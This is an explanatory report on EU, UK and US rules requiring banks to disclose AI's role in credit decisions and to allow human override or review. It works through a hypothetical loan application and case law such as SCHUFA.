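# Disclosing AI in financial decisions and letting people overrule it: the rules and how banks carry them out

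## How AI enters a bank's decisions, and what disclosure and override mean

Financial rules in many countries impose duties of disclosure and override on banks that use artificial intelligence (AI). Disclosure means telling people that AI contributed to a decision about their money, or explaining the result to them. Override means ensuring that a person can change that decision. These duties are most visible when a bank refuses a loan, but AI can also block a card payment, raise a fraud alert or assign a risk grade to a company.

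An AI-generated determination is any score, classification, recommendation or decision about a person or transaction that an AI system produces in whole or in part. Its influence on the final decision varies widely, even within one bank and one product.

### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a nurse applies through a bank's app for a four-year loan of £8,000. The figures that follow are invented, but the sequence of steps is common.

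The bank first gathers what the applicant typed, a credit bureau's file on her past borrowing and, with her permission, her current-account transactions. At this stage, one AI model may sort the transactions into categories such as salary and rent, and estimate her monthly income. Another may check her identity document and phone for signs of fraud, and a false alarm can end the application before anyone has considered her credit. Staff can correct an entry or ask for payslips, but only if someone notices the mistake.

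Next, a scoring model estimates the chance that she will default, and the bank converts the estimate into points. If 600 points means that twenty borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and every 20 points doubles those odds, the odds of repayment at a score *s* are 20 × 2^((*s* − 600)/20) to 1. The nurse scores 590, which gives odds of about 14 to 1, or a 1-in-15 chance of default. Bank staff influence scores earlier, when they choose the data and test the model, but they normally don't change an individual score.

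Managers set the cut-off, which is the score at which the lender's rule changes from decline to approve. If a repaid loan earns the bank £300 and a defaulted one loses it £6,000, the bank breaks even at twenty repaid loans per default, so the cut-off should be 600 and the nurse is declined. If a repaid loan earned £450, the break-even point would fall to about 588 and she would be approved with the same score. Her refusal therefore depends on both a model's estimate and a commercial choice that managers made for all applicants.

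The applicant must also meet the bank's policy rules, whatever her score. She must be an adult, must not be bankrupt, and must not owe more than a set share of her income in repayments. Ordinary software can check these rules, but the income figure came from the transaction model, so an AI error in the first step can make her fail a rule that is checked without AI. An authorized manager can grant an exception.

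Many lenders refer marginal cases to an underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk. If this bank refers every score within 15 points of the cut-off, an underwriter receives the nurse's application with her score, the main factors behind it and a recommendation to decline. The underwriter sees that she changed hospitals in the spring and that the transaction model misclassified two salary payments as gifts. The underwriter can correct the income and run the model again, and if the new score is 606, she qualifies under the bank's own rule. Or the underwriter can leave the score at 590 and approve her anyway, perhaps because she has a permanent contract that the model does not take into account. Only the second is an override, a staff decision that departs from what the model or its cut-off indicates. An override is called low-side when staff approve someone whose score fails the cut-off,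 and high-side when they decline someone whose score passes.

The bank then sends an offer or a refusal. AI may have set the interest rate or drafted the letter. If the bank refuses, the nurse can ask for a person to review the decision.

Ruta Merkeviciute, head of digital finance at the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's rule-maker for banks, argued in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* that humans should check the results of AI credit assessments at numerous points in the chain, not just at the end. In the nurse's case, for example, an underwriter who saw only "590, decline" would have had no reason to open the salary records.

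### Three arrangements

If the nurse had scored 640, the bank would probably have approved her in seconds with no employee involved. Lawyers call this a solely automated decision, meaning one made without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome considers the case before the decision takes effect. The managers who chose the cut-off do not count, because they never considered her case.

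At 590 the machine recommends and a person decides. This is formally a human decision, but whether it is one in practice depends on the underwriter, who may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. If the underwriter confirms every recommendation without reading it, the machine is in effect making the decision, as in the first arrangement, and the form will not show this.

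In the third arrangement, the machine supplies analysis that a person uses, as is often the case in lending to companies. An analyst writes a credit memo, which sets out the borrower's finances and the case for lending, and a committee reads it and votes. A language model may now draft the memo, and another model may supply a cash flow forecast shown on a dashboard. The memo includes an AI-generated determination if it contains a risk grade or a recommendation, but not if it only summarizes the accounts, though a summary that leaves out a lawsuit can influence the committee just as much. People lose track of AI's part most easily in this arrangement, because a sentence drafted by a model looks like one written by the analyst.

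Banks use AI in all of these ways. The EBA (2025) listed customer profiling, summarising documents and scoring individuals' creditworthiness among the uses in EU banks. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) covered 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms. Of those firms, 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling and 75% for data visualisation. Not all of that visualisation informs decisions about customers, but rules covering only AI that makes decisions itself would probably miss much of what banks do with AI.

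### How many uses decide automatically

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, presents the newest British figures, from the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI. Of the 105 firms that answered detailed questions about agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps), 80% used them to support decisions, 46% let them act within predefined rules, and 22% let them act with human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes.

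These numbers do not measure how many loan decisions a machine makes alone, because a scoring model with a cut-off can refuse thousands of applicants a day without being an agent. The survey's previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), came closer because it counted every kind of AI use. The 118 firms that responded reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses. They classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions itself but is designed to involve human oversight in critical or ambiguous cases. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of all uses.

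The 2% figure for 2024 is a share of uses, while the 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, so comparing them does not show whether anything has changed. Neither figure measures the number of decisions. One automated lending system counts as a single use whether it handles fifty applications a year or a million, so a small share of uses may account for a large share of the decisions that customers receive.

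### Who needs to know what

An AI system in a bank has two kinds of "users". A customer needs to know that an automated tool is involved, what counted against her, and whom to ask for a second look. An underwriter or analyst needs to know which figures and passages came from AI, what data went into them, whether a colleague has checked them, and how far the bank allows staff to depart from them. If no one has explained a score to bank staff, they cannot explain it to the customer. Merkeviciute told Insurance Journal that bankers should always be able to spell out to customers how the bank uses AI and how it reaches outcomes. That is a demanding standard, since 46% of firms in the Bank of England's 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because they had bought it from someone else. According to DIGIT, by 2026 outside suppliers provided 39% of reported AI systems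 and 53% of those that firms rated highly material.

Rules about disclosure ask for one or more of three separate statements.

- AI will be used. A pre-use notice says, before any decision, that an automated tool will take part. The nurse could then send payslips with her application, or apply elsewhere.
- AI was used. A sentence in the decision letter can say this to a customer. For staff the equivalent is an AI label, a mark in a tool or document showing that a value or passage came from AI and whether a person has checked it.
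- Why this result. The lender gives the factors that decided the case, often as reason codes, short standard phrases such as "income too low for amount requested". In the United States the document that carries the reasons, or the right to ask for them, is the adverse action notice.

A bank can make any one of these statements without the others. A refusal letter may give accurate reasons without mentioning AI, and a privacy notice may mention automated tools only in general terms that don't explain a particular refusal. The reasons are the most useful to the nurse, because if she had read "income too low", she would have known to check the salary payments that were misread. She could not have acted on the fact that the bank used AI.

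### Three powers to intervene

"Override" is used loosely for three powers that belong to different people. One is the staff override, in which an employee such as an underwriter departs from the model's result, usually before the customer hears anything. Another is human review, in which a customer asks a person to reconsider a decision the bank has already made. Unlike a staff override, human review depends on disclosure, because few people will contest an automated decision if they do not know one was made.

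The third power is to stop the system, and it belongs to managers or risk officers. Suppose a payroll company changes its payment references, and the transaction model then calculates zero income for every employee the company pays. Underwriters could correct the cases they see, but they would never see most of them, so it would be sensible to switch the model off until someone repairs it. The bank would then need a replacement, such as an older scorecard or enough staff to assess applications by hand. ECB Banking Supervision, the part of the European Central Bank that oversees the euro area's largest banks, reported from its workshops on credit scoring and fraud detection that few banks had explicit fallback procedures for AI failures. Banks relied instead on their general controls for model risk. A bank with no fallback would have to stop lending if it stopped its system, so its power to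 do so is mainly theoretical.

### Law and supervisory guidance

Some of these duties are binding law, and others are supervisory guidance, which sets out what a regulator expects. A bank that breaks a statute or a formal regulation can face a fine, a court order or, in some cases, a claim from the customer. Departing from guidance does not by itself break the law. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) is a softer kind of supervisory material that gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from the FCA's supervisory work and its testing programmes for firms. Such documents still matter because the regulator that writes them also examines the bank, and it can treat a departure as evidence that the bank has breached a broader binding rule, such as a duty to manage its risks soundly. Banks therefore tend to follow guidance or record why they did not. The difference between law and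 guidance matters more to customers, because guidance seldom gives them anything to enforce.

### The reasons for the duties, and the main doubt

The most practical reason to require disclosure and override is to correct errors. Models work from partial records, and the applicant often knows the missing fact. She can supply it only if she knows what the bank relied on, and someone must then have the power to change the decision.

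A second argument, based on dignity, is that a person facing a serious refusal should be able to put her case to someone who can understand it, even if the machine was right. This argument does not depend on error rates, so better models do not weaken it. Evidence of public unease also supports it, though only indirectly. techUK (2026), a trade association, reported from an industry panel that only around 2% of UK consumers are comfortable with AI making fully autonomous decisions on their behalf, but this figure concerns AI acting for customers rather than judging them.

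Somebody also has to answer for a decision that turns out to be wrong or unlawful, and regulators and financial firms disagree about who. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated institution, but only 18% of firms did. Firms more often preferred to assign responsibility case by case. If a named person approved the loan and there is a record of why, an inquiry at least has somewhere to start.

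The main concern is that the human check may be a formality. An underwriter with eighty referrals in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, and accepting the system's recommendation is quicker than challenging it. If the bank also requires a written justification for every override but none for agreement, staff have another reason to agree. The underwriter then signs off on the decision, and perhaps takes the blame for it, without having assessed it independently.

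Some regulators now share the doubt, at least for generative AI, the kind that produces text. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026), an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider human oversight of individual outputs inadequate for managing the risk. They want institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. That would help with the payroll fault, which no reviewer working case by case could have contained, but it would help less with the nurse's problem, which was two misread payments in a process that may have been working well for almost everyone else.

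## The rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European law deals with this subject mainly by giving individual applicants, like the nurse whose salary payments a model misread, rights against the lender. Much of the legal detail concerns when those rights apply. In the EU they come from three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the handling of personal data since 2018. A new Consumer Credit Directive has applied to most personal loans since 20 November 2026, and the AI Act will add duties specific to credit scoring in December 2027. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 it replaced the article on automated decisions with more permissive ones.

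### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR's duties apply to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Banks and the credit bureaus that sell them scores are both controllers.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so there is little dispute that the article covers instant declines. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that this right is a prohibition in principle, so a lender can breach it even if no customer objects.

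The prohibition has three exceptions. A decision may be fully automated when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. An online lender usually relies on the contract exception. Even then, the applicant can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. These rights make up the GDPR's form of human review. The lender normally has a month to answer such a request. Article 22 sets no qualifications for the reviewer.

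A tighter limit applies to data that reveal health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent, or for reasons of substantial public interest with a basis in law. A bank could fall under this limit without realising it if its model uses current-account transactions, because these include payments for clinic bills and union dues.

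Articles 13 to 15 cover what the lender tells people. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the applicant herself, and Article 14 when it gets them elsewhere, such as from a credit bureau. In both cases the bank must tell her, without being asked, that it uses automated decision-making, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the likely consequences. Banks generally put this pre-use notice in a privacy policy. Article 15 lets her ask for the same kind of information later, when she has a particular result to understand.

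None of these articles requires a bank to put reasons in the refusal letter, so the applicant has to ask for them. Because the duty to explain the logic applies to solely automated decisions, a bank whose underwriters actually make the decision may have to give the applicant only a copy of her data and the ordinary information about how it uses that data.

### When the credit score is itself the decision

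That was the issue in SCHUFA, a case about a German credit bureau that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the results to lenders and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from the bureau. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

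The Court of Justice of the EU identified three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a person's probability of repayment. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. As for its effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The Court of Justice therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person.

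The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could demand one from the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the bureau arrived at its score and so could not explain it to her.

A bureau whose scores lenders rely on this heavily must now qualify for one of the exceptions. The Wiesbaden court considered the exception for national law but doubted that Germany had a suitable provision, because the German statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation. The Court of Justice left that assessment to the German judges, but added that any such law must contain safeguards, including human intervention, and cannot exempt a bureau from the GDPR's general principles.

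Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the ruling treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. If a bank could show that applicants with poor scores often get loans after an underwriter has looked at their payslips, the same score would probably not count as a decision. The bureau's legal position therefore depends on how its clients use the score, which it does not control and may not be able to see.

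It is less clear how far this reasoning applies to a bank that scores applicants itself. Such a bank holds the score and makes the decision, so the gap in protection that worried the judges does not arise in the same form. Having an underwriter sign every refusal still gives the bank little assurance, because the fact that mattered most in SCHUFA is present if nearly all low scores end in refusal.

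### What the lender has to explain, and what it may keep secret

SCHUFA established that a bureau can owe an explanation, but not how full it must be. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed that question in February 2025, in a case about the Austrian arm of the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company cited trade secrecy. It told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed to her suggested very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

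An Austrian court had already found that the company had broken the law, and a court in Vienna had to decide how the company should comply with that judgment. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

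The Court of Justice held that a controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this requirement. A controller must give this explanation even if its model is complex. The court reasoned that the right to an explanation is meant to let people contest a decision, which they cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it.

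They also suggested that one way to explain a score is to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. With invented incomes, the nurse's explanation might be: "We recorded your monthly income as £1,900. If it had been £2,600, your score would have been 606 instead of 590, and we would have approved the loan." This reveals almost nothing about the model's weights, but it would prompt her to check her payslips. A model with forty inputs allows many such explanations, though, and the ruling doesn't specify which a lender should give.

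Trade secrets keep some protection. A company that believes a full answer would expose a secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The EU Court of Justice held that EU law precludes such a rule, because the interests must be weighed case by case. So a bank can refuse to give a customer its source code, but it cannot decide for itself that secrecy outweighs her right to an explanation. Relying on a vendor's secrecy is not safe either, so a bank that buys a scoring model would do well to secure the information it needs in the contract.

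### The proposed reform of Article 22

Article 22 may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's member states, which negotiate in the Council, seem to have shared some of that concern, since an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

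A narrower proposal, on the contract exception, remained in the Council's text at least until June. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May contained a recital, an explanatory passage in the preamble, stating that a controller may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. At present a regulator can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan contract if the bank has underwriters who could do the work, and the recital would largely remove that argument. The draft would also have a controller choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. In June the Council's presidency circulated a note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), listing the main ways its text would simplify the GDPR. The list did not include Article 22, and the recital was unchanged.

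Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, two weeks after a first attempt failed. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that talks can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, and that the file has drawn more than 1,000 amendments there. White also reported, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Until the two institutions agree on a final text, Article 22 keeps its original wording, and a bank should not design its systems around the proposed wording.

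### The Consumer Credit Directive

For personal loans, a newer law now often matters more than Article 22. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) replaced consumer credit rules from 2008. According to a summary of the final act, European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), the directive extends to loans below €200 and buy-now-pay-later products. It excludes credit above €100,000 and loans for buying land or buildings. Home loans come under an older mortgage directive, which requires lenders to tell rejected applicants if the decision was automated but doesn't give them the right to human intervention that the new directive does.

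The central provision, Article 18(8), applies whenever the assessment of a person's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. If an underwriter reads the whole file, considers the score alongside payslips and then refuses credit, Article 18(8) applies but Article 22 does not. Nearly every modern lender scores applicants by computer, so few refusals will fall outside Article 18(8). It also covers old-fashioned scorecards that do not use AI, because they too process data automatically.

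The consumer then has the right to human intervention from the lender, which the directive defines as three things:

- a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision
- the chance to express her own point of view to the lender
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on whether to grant the credit.

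This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it covers the assessment as well as the decision. The nurse could contest the income figure that went into her score, and the bank would have to look at it again. But she has no right to the loan. Article 18(8) also sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different employee to carry it out, so a bank could send the file back to the person who refused the loan.

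Lenders must also disclose some of this without being asked. Under Article 18(9), a lender that rejects an application must inform the consumer without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. Where applicable, it must also tell her that the assessment was "based on automated processing of data", that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. Article 18(8) separately requires that consumers learn of their right to human intervention, so a bank would gain little by omitting these statements on the argument that an assessment which merely involves automation is not "based on" it. When a refusal follows a search of a credit database, Article 19 requires the lender to disclose the result and identify the database.

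The directive covers staff overrides in less detail, but Article 18 does constrain them. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations under the agreement. An underwriter who wants to approve someone below the cut-off therefore needs an assessment that supports approval. The nurse's permanent contract, which the model did not take into account, would be a good reason to approve her, provided that the underwriter includes it in the assessment. The lender must document its procedures and the information it relied on. It also bears the risk of a mistaken approval, because it cannot later cancel the loan or make its terms worse for the borrower because it assessed her incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. Assessments may not use social networks as a source or rely exclusively on a person's credit history.

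Article 13 applies earlier, when a lender presents a consumer with a personalised offer based on automated processing of her data. The lender must clearly tell her that the offer was produced this way. A pre-approved loan at 7.9% in a banking app is a likely example. Under this article, the lender need not explain why the rate is 7.9% rather than 6.9%.

A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law before it gives people rights against a private company. Member states had until 20 November 2025 to do so, a year before the rules began to apply. In a country that missed the deadline, a refused applicant generally cannot rely on Article 18(8) against her bank in court, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can. She could still rely on the GDPR, which applies directly. Laws may also differ among countries that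 met the deadline, because the directive lets each one decide, for example, whether to exempt some deferred debit cards or require lenders to consult a credit database. A bank that lends in several countries will therefore have to check each country's law before it can use the same refusal letter in all of them.

### The AI Act and banking supervision

The GDPR and the credit directive give rights to individuals. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, works more like product safety law and imposes duties on the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

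The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores, but expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. This entry covers only natural persons, so it also excludes models that grade companies. In the nurse's application, the scoring model would be high-risk and the fraud check would not, even though either could have ended her application.

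Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stop the system, and decide in a particular situation to disregard, override or reverse its output. Providers are also expected to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A screen showing an underwriter only "590, decline" would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

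Article 26 puts the matching duties on the bank as deployer. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system's performance and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them. Like the credit directive's rights, this notice applies even when the decision is not solely automated. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Banks keep them as part of the records that financial law already requires. These logs record what the model produced and when, but not necessarily how the underwriter assessed it.

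Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the system's output and significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide such a right. Article 86 may therefore add little for a personal loan, where the credit directive already provides similar protection, and more for a mortgage.

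None of these high-risk duties binds lenders yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, and EU lawmakers separated the AI Act changes from the rest of the Digital Omnibus because that deadline was so close, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported that member states confirmed a deal with Parliament on 13 May. The amendment has since become law and postpones the duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. The right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will take effect at the same time.

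The transparency duties in Article 50 already apply, but they have little to do with scores. A provider must design a chatbot or similar system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Article 50 does not require a bank to tell a customer that a language model drafted her refusal letter, because the letter goes to her and not to the public. But if she asks a chatbot why the bank refused her, she should know that she is talking to AI.

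The European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions. It considers the two complementary, though it expects that banks and supervisors will need to do some work to integrate them, and it saw no immediate need for new guidelines. This is plausible, because its 2020 guidelines on loan origination already cover much of the same ground. Under these guidelines, a bank that uses automated models for credit decisions should understand the models' inputs, assumptions and limitations, be able to trace their outputs, and have procedures for overrides and escalation. A European bank that follows them will therefore have an override process well before December 2027. Under the AI Act, a bank that complies with financial-sector governance rules also meets the Act's monitoring duty.

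### The United Kingdom's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK has neither the new credit directive nor the AI Act, so it relies more on data protection law. That law now differs from the EU's. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D, which Parliament enacted in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, replaced the UK's copy of Article 22.

British law used to prohibit lenders from making fully automated decisions unless the decision was necessary for a contract, the customer had explicitly consented or a specific statute allowed it. Lenders can now generally rely on any of the ordinary lawful grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. The change may make little difference when someone applies for a loan, since lenders could already argue that automation was necessary for the contract. It matters more when the customer hasn't requested a decision, such as when a system lowers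 their credit limit.

Two restrictions on automated decision-making (ADM) remain, according to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, still require explicit consent or a combination of legal grounds and substantial public interest. Organisations also cannot rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a purpose such as preventing crime that the law has approved in advance so that they need not weigh it against people's rights. A bank whose system freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud, with no employee involved, therefore needs another legal ground. If it chooses ordinary legitimate interests, it must weigh its purpose against people's rights.

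The wider permission comes with safeguards, which Article 22C requires for every significant decision that is solely automated. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards resemble the old Article 22 rights but add an express duty to inform. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, so which decisions count as solely automated could change without another Act of Parliament.

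The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, which Article 22A defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026 sets out how to judge whether involvement is meaningful. The reviewer should examine each decision while the review can still affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change the decision. They should be trained well enough to understand the system's logic, outputs and limits, and should take account of the data behind the decision. The ICO expects this in every case, because checking only a sample leaves the other decisions with no human involvement. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part.

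The human involvement also has to come before the organisation applies the decision to the customer. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's profiling system decides whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO treats this as lacking meaningful involvement. Designing the system or merely typing in the data doesn't count either.

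An underwriter who confirms whatever the system recommends would probably fail this test. But the draft sets no minimum time per case and no target for how often reviewers should disagree with the system, so a bank will have to show from its own records that its underwriters do more than confirm recommendations.

The draft also distinguishes making a decision from mechanically applying a rule that a human has already set. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made its decision in advance, and the terminal applies it. By that logic, a system that refuses every applicant under 18 is not making a decision. The argument is weaker for a lender's limit on repayments as a share of income, because the income figure may come from a model that has evaluated the applicant's transactions, and the ICO regards an outcome that depends on such an evaluation as a decision. The ICO also says that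 freezing an account over suspected fraud can be a significant decision, and it lists the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of one.

This guidance is still a draft, and the final wording may differ. British courts may take the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings into account but need not follow them, because both came after EU law stopped binding the UK at the end of 2020. The ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion that may influence the actions taken, and this would at least allow a court to treat a bureau's score as a decision, as the EU court did in SCHUFA.

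### What the UK's financial regulators add

Because the safeguards in Article 22C apply only to solely automated decisions, a British customer whose case went to an underwriter has no right of review like the one in the credit directive. The Consumer Duty, a set of binding FCA rules in force since July 2023, fills some of the gap by requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It contains no specific duty to disclose AI, but firms must communicate in a way that customers are likely to understand. A refusal letter so vague that the nurse cannot tell what to correct would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Firms must also support customers without putting unreasonable obstacles in their way, and a review that she can reach only after three rounds with a chatbot would also seem to fall short. Finally, firms have to monitor the outcomes their customers receive, which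 could reveal a fault like the payroll company's changed references.

Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Duty, but they can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair in each case. The FCA can investigate and fine firms.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, focuses on the risks that models pose to the bank itself. Its supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and covers models bought from vendors as well as those built in-house. The PRA expects a bank to keep an inventory of its models, rank them by risk, have people independent of the developers validate them, and make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. It also expects banks to be able to adjust a model's results or restrict its use when it performs badly, which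 is close to the power to stop a system.

These expectations protect the bank from its models more than they protect the applicant, who has no role in them. SS1/23 also formally applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, mostly the larger banks. A small digital lender that lets a model make nearly all its credit decisions can therefore fall outside it.

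## The rules in the United States

American federal law requires lenders to give refused borrowers the reasons for the refusal, whereas under European law borrowers mostly have to ask for them. No general federal rule requires lenders to disclose that they used AI in a credit decision or entitles borrowers to have a person reconsider it. State law will fill part of this gap on 1 January 2027, when Colorado's new act takes effect and businesses must start complying with California's rules on automated decisions. Colorado's act covers ordinary bank lending, but California's rules mostly do not.

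### The reasons a lender must give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in lending. It also requires lenders to explain refusals, partly because having to give reasons makes it harder to hide an unlawful one. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, sets out the details in Regulation B, which it can amend.

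Under Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses the application, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the reasons or tells the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender may also have to send a notice when it closes an account or worsens its terms, but not when it is responding to a missed payment.

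Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name the factors it actually used, even if their connection with creditworthiness seems odd, but it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

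If the nurse had applied to an American bank, it might have given "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as a reason in its letter to her. The bank would not have had to tell her which income figure it used or what figure would have been enough, although the EU's Court of Justice suggested that lenders might do so. Extracting such reasons from a complex model is a separate technical problem.

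The commentary also covers cases like hers, in which a score falls into a grey band and an underwriter then decides. The lender must give reasons from both the scoring and the underwriter's review. If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, led to automatic denial, the lender must name that fact. The duty is the same whether a machine or a person refused her, so American lenders and courts have not needed to settle what counts as meaningful human involvement, a question on which much European law depends.

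Regulation B also covers business credit, unlike the European consumer rules. Firms with annual revenue of up to $1 million get much the same notice as individuals, while larger firms must ask in writing for the reasons.

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when information from a credit bureau contributed to the refusal. The lender must then name the bureau, disclose any credit score it used along with the main factors that lowered it, and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute errors in it. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute. This is the closest federal law comes to a right of review, but it covers only the file, and the lender has no duty to reopen the application afterwards. A dispute would not have helped the nurse, because the bank's own model misread her salary.

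These duties are legally binding. A borrower can sue under ECOA for her actual losses, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case.

### What the CFPB withdrew and what it left alone

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 addressed lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to explain. The CFPB said that these lenders still had to give specific reasons, and that a lender that could not do so therefore could not lawfully use the model for credit decisions.

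In the second, Circular 2023-03, CFPB (2024) said that lenders using AI cannot rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms when none of those reasons accurately describes the case. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

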